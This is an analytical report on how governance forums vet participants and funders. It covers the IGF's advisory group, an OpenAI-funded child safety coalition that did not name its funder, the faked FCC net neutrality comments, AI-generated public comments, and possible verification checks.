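The evidence for capture by large companies is weak. None of the nine private sector members of the 2026 advisory group works for Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, although one works for the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents both big and small firms. Capture through funding is more plausible. The forum has relied on a trust fund, and under the terms of reference, advisory group members are expected to seek new contributions to it. Because they also choose the sessions, they have a reason to please donors. At the 2025 meeting, Byron Holland of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority proposed raising money from every sector so that no group had too much influence, according to Digital Watch's *WS #173 Action Oriented Solutions to Strengthen the IGF*.

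Governments have more formal weight. They held 22 of 46 places on the first advisory group in 2006, BTW Media reports, and had also proposed some of the non-governmental members. In 2026 they held a smaller share, 13 of 40, but this excludes the seats of former host countries, which fall outside the 40% ceiling. Twelve of these countries had named officials, and hosts had also named two non-officials. Including these 14 people brings the government share to about 45%. Rough consensus limits what this near-majority could do, though it also lets a determined minority block a proposal.

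The complaint about regular attenders has the most support. For 2025 the UN took nominations only from former members of the advisory group and of the working group that had first proposed the forum. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 MAG Renewal General guidance* justified this by the need for experience during the UN's review of the forum's future. In 2026 nine people who had reached the three-year limit stayed for a fourth term. The forum said that past fluctuations had unbalanced the yearly rotation, and that it might have to make such exceptions for two more years. But 18 of the 40 members were new, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Renewed and MAG Chair Appointed* (2026). New members may still have long experience elsewhere, and several work for established internet bodies such as ICANN and the Internet Society.

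Outsiders can't tell why the UN preferred one candidate to another. *Mapping MAG* (Panday, 2016) examined the group's history using membership data from the secretariat. BTW Media notes that some of the study's claims rest on interviews, but still treats it as good evidence of how little an observer could verify. BTW Media proposes a yearly statement giving the number of candidates by region and sector, how the UN weighed its criteria, and the reasons for any exception. This would reveal far more than the final membership list without identifying rejected candidates.

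### Whether open talk needs vetting

BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* argues that the forum's lack of power protects its openness. The summit supports this argument. Governments there fought over who could enter partly because they were negotiating a text, and they have less reason to fight over a forum that gives them nothing to sign. Vetting 9,000 people would also be expensive, and much of the burden would fall on honest groups with vulnerable donors. An extra person in the audience, or online, takes nothing from anyone else.

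Panel places at the IGF are scarce, like the speaking slots that Chinese government-organised groups filled at the UN Human Rights Council. In an hour-long session with five speakers, the audience would have no easy way to learn that two of them shared a funder.

The forum's summaries also matter. The Tunis Agenda allows the forum to make recommendations "where appropriate", and its policy networks can produce reports that officials later quote, which gives the people who draft them influence that listeners lack.

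The argument justifies open registration, but it doesn't justify asking no questions of people who hold scarce places. The forum could ask advisory group members, session organisers, speakers and report drafters for a short statement of interest covering employers, clients and main funders. Speakers at risk could give it to the secretariat in confidence. The advisory group's terms of reference contain no rule on conflicts of interest, so they don't stop a member from judging a proposal from their own employer. The MRU IGF, a smaller forum covering the Mano River countries of West Africa, already requires its programme committee to declare such conflicts. ICANN's experience suggests that declarations would not catch a careful liar, but journalists could at least try to disprove a false one.

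### What changed in December 2025

Until 2025, governments had to renew the forum's mandate for it to continue. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, made it a permanent UN forum with a continuing secretariat. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund it sustainably. If the money comes from the regular UN budget, the advisory group will have less need to seek donors.

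The resolution did not change who may register, and its section on the forum has no vetting rule. Governments asked for wider participation from developing countries and underrepresented communities, and for yearly progress reports, but set no targets. The advisory group's chair from 2020 had already said, in van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses (2021), *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism*, that calls for a more inclusive forum tended to be broad and open-ended.

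Governments called on UN bodies working on digital policy to take the forum's outcomes into account, which makes it more important to know who wrote them. The outcomes are still not binding, but it is harder to dismiss the forum as only talk than it was in 2006.

The resolution also calls for a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders" but does not define participation. Observers at the summit's drafting talks were promised the same thing, but they got half an hour a day and were excluded when governments reached the hardest points.

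## A child safety coalition funded by OpenAI

The IGF doesn't ask participants about money, so nobody there can look up who pays a speaker. In California in early 2026, a committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child safety groups to back its proposals for regulating chatbots. A public register showed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was paying for the committee, but at least three groups joined without knowing this.

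### Two ballot measures become one

Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that publishes ratings and research for families and campaigns for children's online safety, chose this route after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill AB 1064 in October 2025. The nonprofit had sponsored the bill, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots (AI systems that act like a friend or partner) that might encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

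On 22 October Common Sense Media filed its measure, and on 5 December OpenAI filed a rival one, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win, so a weaker measure could have cancelled a stronger one by getting more votes.

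On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which says it wrote the text, listed age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits and a ban on simulated romance with children among its provisions. But the text dropped some of the group's original demands, including bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexual talk, CalMatters noted. Families also lost the right to sue under the measure, which left enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

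OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. A company can properly seek a credible partner, as long as the people it wants to persuade can see that the company is involved.

Other child safety groups disliked the measure's text and how it came about. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said his first worry was that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out its usual allies, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. On 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent four legislators a letter with eight signatures. They objected that the measure counted only significant physical injury as severe harm, appeared to bar class actions,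 and hid audit results from the public. The legislature could amend the measure only with a supermajority.

Their claim that OpenAI would probably escape the privacy rules as a nonprofit is weaker. In a state filing, the company describes a limited liability company that is 99% owned by another company, of which Microsoft is a member. Common Sense Media did not answer the individual points, but said the measure would be the country's strongest law on young people and AI.

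In March a wider group asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote in a letter, according to EPIC (2026), which signed it. They cited at least seven families who had sued over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that the families linked to ChatGPT. These groups saw OpenAI's involvement as a reason to oppose the measure, so a request for support that didn't name the company left out information they would have wanted.

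### What the emails left out

The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, first reported the story on 1 April 2026. The fullest summary of its findings is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026), published on the blog of a VPN company, which has a commercial reason to oppose online age checks.

Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, but it is unclear how much of that went to the coalition. The Standard found that OpenAI provided all of the coalition's money.

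In February the coalition's emails to child safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer. Later that month Common Sense Media met some of the measure's opponents, and the measure's backers put the ballot campaign on hold and turned to the legislature. In March the coalition's public relations firms wrote again, asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". These messages did not mention OpenAI at all, and neither did the coalition's homepage or list of members when it launched publicly on 17 March.

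The coalition probably dropped the fine print naming its funder because the law no longer required it. California requires printed political advertisements to name the committee's top funders, and even a small newspaper advertisement must name the largest contributor of $50,000 or more (California Fair Political Practices Commission [FPPC], 2025). A flyer for a ballot measure would fall under such a rule, but a list of principles with no measure attached probably would not.

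The launch list had fourteen organisations. Two resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third told the Standard that it first heard of the connection from the reporter. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay had found out for himself and declined to join. He wanted parents, advocates and health professionals, not the industry, to decide how to regulate AI, Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. Another nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but would not call them lies.

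The emails also named State Assembly members whose offices were supposedly working with the coalition. Those offices told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with it, and one did not know who its members were. This is a failure of authority as well as backing, because the coalition used legislators' names without their agreement.

Television coverage gave a similar impression. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report that described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition. Viewers would have had little reason to suspect that OpenAI's lawyers had set it up.

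### What can be said for OpenAI

OpenAI had announced its support for the Act in January, so anyone searching for it would have found the company's name. The fourteen organisations were real, unlike the people whose names appeared on fabricated comments in the US net neutrality debate. The Standard found the March principles vague and fairly uncontroversial, and most of the fourteen evidently stayed on the list. Some may have already known about OpenAI's involvement or not cared.

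The emails are still hard to defend. An endorsement from a children's charity was valuable because it looked independent of the company, as Lehane's remark about credibility implies. A charity might gladly endorse a principle but refuse to be associated with a company whose product it considers dangerous.

Some of the coverage also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a personal motive, because he chairs World, a company that sells identity checks, and the Act would have required age checks. The evidence is circumstantial. Bennett and colleagues complained that the measure would let AI developers use their own age systems, and OpenAI has one, so it would not have needed to buy World's product.

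OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo. Two months later, it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that groups campaigning on AI should be "honest about whom they represent" and should not use astroturfing. It added that it had given nothing to super PACs (American committees that can spend without limit on elections) or to candidates. That is consistent with its funding of the coalition, since a committee set up for a ballot measure is neither. But the statement never mentions the coalition, a political committee that OpenAI had sponsored that year.

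The company has continued to claim credit for the Act. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice-president for global policy, urged Newsom to sign a new bill, SB 1119, and listed work on the Act among OpenAI's contributions to it. O'Leary did not mention the coalition, despite having signed the state filing about it.

### A register that nobody read

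That filing was OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which O'Leary signed under penalty of perjury on 22 January. It gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety A", and the box on the form cuts off the rest. The state therefore had a written record of OpenAI's role before the February emails went out.

The name follows from a rule in FPPC's *Sponsored Committee Fact Sheet* (2020). A committee must include its sponsor in its own name, and an organisation is a sponsor if it does any one of four things:

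- It provides 80% or more of the committee's contributions, counting money from its members, officers, employees and shareholders.
- It collects contributions through payroll deductions or dues.
- It does all or nearly all of the committee's administration.
- It sets the policy for raising or spending the committee's money.

This is a good definition because it covers control as well as payment. Even so, the registered name could mislead readers, because it lists OpenAI beside what appears to be a category of child safety groups, as if they shared the cost, when OpenAI reportedly paid for everything. The name and the report can both be accurate under the rule, since a group can be a sponsor without contributing money.

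The greater weakness was that the coalition used a shorter name in public. To find the longer one, the director of a small charity would have had to suspect that the coalition was a political committee, know that California keeps a register of these committees, and search it. Few people do that before endorsing a page of child safety principles.

Forums that collect declarations in a database also depend on somebody checking them. ECOSOC accredited a for-profit company in Virginia that had apparently declared its status. ICANN's statements of interest and the WHO's register are useful to people who already have a reason to consult them. For everyone else, the information needs to appear alongside the claim. A forum could print an organisation's dominant funder beside its name on speakers' lists and on the papers it submits, and require accredited groups to use their full registered name when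 recruiting others to sign a statement.

It could also write to the co-signers of any joint statement, name the main funder and ask each one to confirm. For the coalition, this would have taken fourteen emails and very probably found the members that didn't know about the funder. Staff may not have time to contact everyone who signed a letter with a thousand signatures, but they could contact a sample.

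Publishing only dominant funders would burden honest groups little, since an activist's individual donors would stay private. Funders could still avoid any threshold. The company behind the fictional Global Alliance of Small AI Developers pays exactly 80% of the group's budget, so it would be a sponsor under California's rule. It could cut its share to 79% and ask a friendly supplier to pay the difference, but this would work only if nobody asked who controls the spending.

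### How people respond to hidden funders

Front groups are only worth paying for if audiences believe them, and experiments suggest that they do. In *Astroturfing Global Warming* (Cho, Martens and colleagues, 2011), students used climate change websites that resembled those of either grassroots groups or corporate front groups. Students who used the front-group sites became less certain about what causes global warming and about humanity's part in it. That uncertainty may be all a sponsor needs, because people who draft rules tend to postpone what they are unsure about.

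Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested campaigns by groups whose names concealed the companies behind them. The campaigns moved opinion in the sponsors' favour, but backfired on them when the experimenters exposed the deception. The researchers also found evidence that warning people in advance helped them resist the campaigns.

Naming donors seems to help as well. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that American election advertisements from an unknown group were more effective than those from a candidate, partly because viewers found the group more credible. Information about the group's donors reduced that advantage. Participants in these experiments were shown the information directly, a far more favourable condition for disclosure than an entry in a state register. They were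 also students or members of the public, whereas diplomats know more about lobbying but read many more statements and have less time for each.

A forum might also try to identify front groups from what they write. *Detecting Astroturf Lobbying Movements* (Lits, 2020) compared how groups in the American debate on shale gas framed the subject. The groups it classed as astroturf emphasised significantly different things from genuine NGOs, so they could be identified. This method would probably not have worked well on the coalition, whose principles were close to what any children's charity might say. The coalition's omissions might have been more revealing, since liability and the right to sue mattered a great deal to the critics. But an honest group may also omit those issues or hold an unusual opinion, so the result could justify asking a group about its funding but not refusing to admit it.

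### When the question about money becomes a weapon

OpenAI had been asking about other people's backers before anyone asked who funded the coalition. In 2025 civic and nonprofit leaders petitioned California's attorney general over the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) replied to the attorney general that the petitioners' positions echoed those of "competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". It also said it looked forward to working with the petitioners.

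Later that year, OpenAI's lawyers used its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival, to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised the company. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that October. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages with legislators and others. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. Calvin denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

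Kwon's question was fair, because the court and the public would want to know if a litigant were secretly paying supposedly independent critics of the other side. But Calvin's messages to legislators about a bill have little to do with that, and a small nonprofit must pay lawyers to answer even a mistaken demand. It also matters that OpenAI, like the governments on ECOSOC's committee, had the power to demand answers from a group that had criticised it.

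Newspapers can ask the same question without a court. In a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) charged that allies of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, were backing organisations that warn about AI. Readers of those warnings have a legitimate interest in who funds them, because AI rules can hurt one company more than another. But "allies" can cover very different relationships. A company that writes a group's reports has far more say over the group than a wealthy individual who owns some of the company's shares and is worried about AI.

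OpenAI makes this distinction about its president, Greg Brockman, who has supported Leading the Future, a political group active on AI policy. OpenAI says that he did so in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the group nor sees into its operations. Whether or not one accepts this answer, the same standard should apply to donors close to Anthropic. California's rule on sponsors avoids guessing at motives by adding money from an organisation's officers, employees and shareholders to the organisation's own.

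Voters had as much reason to ask who was paying for the ballot measures aimed at OpenAI as for the one about children. One, from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, would have created a state board able to reverse conversions from nonprofit to for-profit status, including OpenAI's. Alexander Oldham filed two more on 1 December 2025, one of which would have required AI companies to get a state commission's approval for their plans to serve the public. That measure was no longer active by 26 February, three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

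A forum can ask these questions more fairly than a rival can. It can ask every applicant the same short questions, only about funding and control, and let an auditor see the names of donors who would be in danger if named publicly. To be fair, it must also require the same evidence to investigate a company's critics as to investigate its supporters.

### Telling an ally from a front

A forum can test separately for the two marks of a front group, direction by another party and concealment of it.

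To test whether the funder directs the group, the forum should ask who founded it, who writes its positions and who could block their publication. The best evidence of independence is a published position that went against the funder's interests. To test whether the group concealed its funding, the forum should read the messages the group sent asking for support and check whether a recipient would have learned from them who was paying. An entry in a register should not be enough to pass.

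For comparison, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million in November 2026 for an international research network. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI has also joined the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that brings together companies, governments and charities. The institute itself publicised the membership.

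| Case | Does OpenAI direct it? | Would people asked for support know? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | Very probably: its lawyers founded the committee and it paid for everything | Only from fine print in February, and not at all in March | Front |
| Common Sense Media, on the joint measure | No, though it gave up some demands in the deal | Yes, from the joint announcement | Open ally |
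| The research network | No, the teams control their conclusions | Yes | Open ally |
| Family Online Safety Institute | No sign of it, as OpenAI is one member among others | Yes | Open ally |

The conclusion about the coalition is less certain than the one about the tobacco growers' association. Internal memos showed that tobacco manufacturers planned to use the farmers as a front, but no comparable document has emerged from OpenAI. Common Sense Media may also have had a real say in what the coalition proposed, since the March principles resembled a measure the nonprofit says it wrote.

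Passing the test on concealment takes little effort. Axios ended its article on the joint measure with a note that OpenAI licenses its stories and helps fund its local newsrooms, and that Axios keeps its editorial independence. Readers can discount the article accordingly. A similar sentence in the coalition's emails would have let the child safety groups take OpenAI's funding into account, though some of them would then have declined.

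It is harder to test whether a funder directs a new group, because the group has had little time to disagree with anyone. The coalition was barely two months old when it launched. A forum could presume that a group speaks for its funder if the funder supplied most of the money and the funder's staff set up the group, unless the group shows otherwise. The invented alliance meets only the first condition, so its twelve members would get the benefit of the doubt at first. They would lose it if the alliance asked other developers to sign a petition without mentioning the company that funds the alliance.

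## Invented supporters: the US net neutrality comments

The organisations in OpenAI's coalition were real, even if some didn't know who was paying. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, received millions of comments in the names of people who had never written them or did not exist. It had asked for comments on its plan to repeal the 2015 net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster delivery.

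The US net neutrality proceeding drew more than 22 million comments, a record. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a report by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, which Arbel (2021) summarised in *New York Attorney General*.

### Who produced the fakes

| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for the broadband industry | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
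| A 19-year-old student in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown, many with foreign postal addresses | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, which also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents show that the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Law&Crime quotes an email from a broadband executive and former FCC chairman who wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

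According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the campaign hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to find real supporters, mainly by placing an invitation to join the campaign beside offers such as discounted children's films. Nearly all of them made up the responses, copying names and addresses they already held and reporting that these people had agreed.

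BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces how the work passed from Broadband for America to a political consultancy, then to a second company and finally to a small advertising firm, which BuzzFeed identified as LCX. The firm said its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records posted online and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. Another comment for repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had been dead for seven years.

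The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. Her report still criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three contractors stood between the client and the names, which made it easy for the client not to know about the fraud. Only the suppliers paid penalties, three in 2021 and three more in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

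| Company | Fake net neutrality comments | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The rows add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because Ifficient was a go-between that bought responses from other lead generators. Lead ID's penalty came to two cents per fake comment, which is unlikely to deter anyone. The investigation also found that lead generators supplied more than a million fake comments to other federal proceedings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. LCX alone fabricated the responses used in about 900,000 comments to two agencies that handle the environment and offshore energy.

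### How the fraud came to light

Groups on both sides of the net neutrality debate raised concerns about fake comments supporting the other side, and both were largely right. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that wanted to keep the rules, warned in May 2017 that comments supporting repeal might be fake, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). In July, a group that supported repeal reported 1.3 million probable fakes in favour of the rules, with addresses in France, Russia and Germany (Fortune, 2017).

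Jeff Kao, a data scientist, compared the texts. In November, Fortune (2017) reported that more than 17 million comments were duplicates or near-duplicates, but many came from legitimate campaigns that gave real people a standard letter to send. The more suspicious comments used synonyms to vary the same text. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, illustrates the method with a sentence from a campaign of 1.3 million comments. If the sentence is divided into eight parts, with three versions of each ("I strongly", "I want to", "I'd like to"), a program can produce 3⁸, or 6,561, different sentences. Someone reading only a few of them would not notice the pattern, but software that compares thousands finds it.

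Other investigators asked people whether they had posted the comments under their names. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 people, and 72% said they had not. Startup Policy Lab wrote to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who answered, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied writing their comments, compared with 4% of the supposed opponents, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017).

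The attorney general later counted 9.3 million fake comments on that side, more than the 4% figure suggests. A survey of this kind finds stolen identities because the real owners can reply, but it misses invented people.

BuzzFeed's reporters had traced some of the firms by 2019. The attorney general's office could also obtain internal documents, which showed the purpose of the industry's campaign.

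### What the comments could and could not change

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to let interested people comment on proposed rules. Weiss explains that an agency must consider each relevant comment and justify its final decision in light of them, but can disregard those that are clearly duplicates or under false names, such as the ten submitted to the FCC under the name "Elvis Presley". Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, so submitting many copies of an argument gives it no more legal weight.

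The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017 by three votes to two, despite lawmakers' concerns about the fake comments. The fraud probably didn't decide the vote, since the chairman already favoured repeal and the industry wanted the comments to give him cover. But the fakes made a lopsided response look evenly divided. Kao concluded that more than 99% of the unique human-written comments opposed repeal, though this doesn't show what Americans as a whole thought, because people who write to regulators aren't a representative sample of the public.

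The fake comments also buried the genuine ones, of which there were perhaps four million. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, warn that large totals can hide the few submissions with information that would improve a rule. The FCC could not always tell heavy public interest from an attack, either. When its comment site went down after a television programme about net neutrality, its chief information officer blamed a cyberattack, but its inspector general concluded that the system had probably been unable to cope with the number of people commenting.

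The people whose names the firms used suffered a different harm. One of them asked New York's investigators, "Who knows what else has been said falsely under my name?"

A comment count can mislead even if nobody invents a person. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use, asked anyone attaching a file how many people the comment represented, and added the answer to the public total without checking it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe raising one total from 310 to more than a million by the next day as a test. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.

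### Comments written by machines

Synonym replacement leaves a pattern because every comment comes from one template. In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid this, using a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He further trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states and generated about 179,000 new ones. He read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

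A program on an old laptop submitted the 1,001 fake comments over four days. The site blocked the laptop after 897 comments, and the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The fakes made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. Weiss had put a tag in each one, and he gave officials a list so that they could remove them.

Weiss then paid 108 people, who had first passed a test on obvious examples, to judge whether each of 20 comments was real or machine-written. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. The judges were online workers, not Medicaid officials, and Weiss had discarded about half of the machine's output by hand. Today's models are far more capable and would need little of that selection.

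Some of the fake comments contained false testimony, such as one written as if by a "social worker for over 35 years". False testimony matters more in a Medicaid consultation than the number of comments, because officials must reject a plan if comments give good evidence that it would not serve the programme's aims.

The best-known recent case is less clear. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, was deciding whether to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 and $50 respectively. It usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it got more than 20,000 emails against this plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the plan seven to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California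 Air Decision*, which republished a Los Angeles Times investigation.

Nobody has established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said it had approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, real supporters could have sent all 20,000 emails with a response rate of only about 4%. But when the district contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written, five replied and three of them said no (Planning Magazine, *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*). Three out of five is alarming, but with so few replies, the true share of forgeries could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

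The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain too. Insiders thought they had almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and according to Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan. Klink didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the plan, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the gas company was behind the emails.

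A San Francisco Chronicle investigation found northern California residents who had never sent the comments on air rules submitted under their names. "This was forged," one of them said. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, describes these cases. It also describes Objector, a British service that finds grounds for opposing a planning application and writes the letter. Its users are real people with real opinions, and the couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a scheme near their home. But an objection that takes minutes gives a council weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels than one that took a weekend.

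California has responded with a law, which passed by final votes of 74 to 0 and 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026) and had been enacted by 30 September (GovBuddy, 2026). It provides that an AI system is not a "person" with a right to comment or request public records. This covers programs that comment in their own names, but the forged comments used people's names. The bill also let agencies use the detection tools that another Californian law requires AI companies to provide. According to the committee, these tools cover audio, images and video, so they may not help with emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would create barriers to participation while doing little about fraud.

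In April, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, began looking for consultants for a project on processing public comments (Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026)).

### Four ways to check a mass of submissions

The simplest check is to email each sender a link and accept the comment only after someone clicks it. This would have stopped most of the broadband industry's fakes, because the lead generators had people's email addresses but no access to their inboxes. The emails would also have warned the people being impersonated. This check wouldn't stop someone who can create inboxes in bulk, but requiring an identity document would. The South Coast district is considering some form of human verification for every submission.

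Checking commenters by confirmation email or identity documents can expose people with good reason not to be named, such as an employee reporting on an employer's AI system or an exile whose family is still at home. Someone else may read the email, and a file of identity documents can leak or reach a government that wants it. Planning Magazine reports a suggestion from Nader Afzalan, a specialist in public participation, that people could prove who they are and then comment anonymously. That would hide their names from readers but not from whoever holds the file, so a body outside the forum should hold it and delete it soon afterwards.

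Sampling takes less work and intrudes on fewer people than contacting everyone. If a tenth of a campaign's names were forged, 30 randomly chosen people who all answered would include at least one victim about 96% of the time. But at the South Coast district's response rate, getting 30 replies would take more than 1,000 emails, and the people who reply may not be typical. Anyone in danger is especially likely to ignore an official's message asking what they wrote. A forum should therefore draw no conclusions from silence, and should leave anonymous comments out of the sample instead of counting them as fakes.

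Software can remove duplicate comments without using names, because it compares only the texts. But this would also remove the honest form letters that Kao found. Form letters help vulnerable people, because a standard text reveals nothing about the sender, while a personal story may identify its author to an employer. A better practice is to group identical letters, read the text once and record how many arrived. Comparing texts is also becoming less useful against fraud, because a language model can write every comment differently.

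The last approach is to ignore the number of comments and judge the reasons they give, as is already the rule in US law. An argument is just as good without a name attached, so this approach burdens anonymous commenters least. It works badly for facts that only the writer knows. An official can't tell a real social worker's anonymous account from the one GPT-2 made up, and will probably discount both. A forum could let such witnesses show their credentials in confidence to one trusted person. Judging reasons also doesn't show how many people share a view. A forum that needs to know that should commission a survey of a random sample, because even genuine comments come only from people who chose to write.

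The New York attorney general also recommended a rule requiring any firm that helps to generate or submit comments to identify itself with each one. This would put the burden on campaign organisers rather than individuals, and under it the South Coast district would at least have learned CiviClick's name at once. The rule would also need to cover the paying client.

If the hypothetical Global Alliance of Small AI Developers sent a forum 5,000 letters from programmers, the forum could ask which firm collected them and who paid that firm. It could then write to a few hundred randomly chosen signatories and tell them who the alliance's main funder is, as it would with the co-signers of a joint statement.

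## What AI forums have checked so far

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other organisations, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its organisers asked non-governmental participants only for an identity document and a letter, although they could have copied checks from ECOSOC, the WHO, the climate talks or ICANN. In 2024 and 2025, nearly 1,000 participants took part in work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT). Companies can use the code to show that they obey the law.

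### The passport and the letter

The Dialogue's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325, 2025). It opens the meeting to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" without specifying who is relevant or who decides. It doesn't mention ECOSOC status. The organisers let companies register under their own names, which ECOSOC's rules still don't allow.

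According to the United Nations registration page, every participant had to upload a passport or national identity card. NGOs, universities and companies also had to upload a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department.

| Question | Evidence the organisers asked for | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The letterhead | A dormant or invented body with a printer |
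| Authority | The signature | A signatory who doesn't hold the post |
| Backing | None | Any sponsor |
| Constituency | None | Any claim about members or the public |

The letter makes it harder to claim an affiliation falsely. At the IGF, participants can name an employer without the employer knowing, whereas here they would have had to forge a signature. But nothing on the page suggests that staff compared signatures or letterheads with an outside record. The people who revived the canners' committee in Geneva controlled its name and website, so they could have written each other valid letters.

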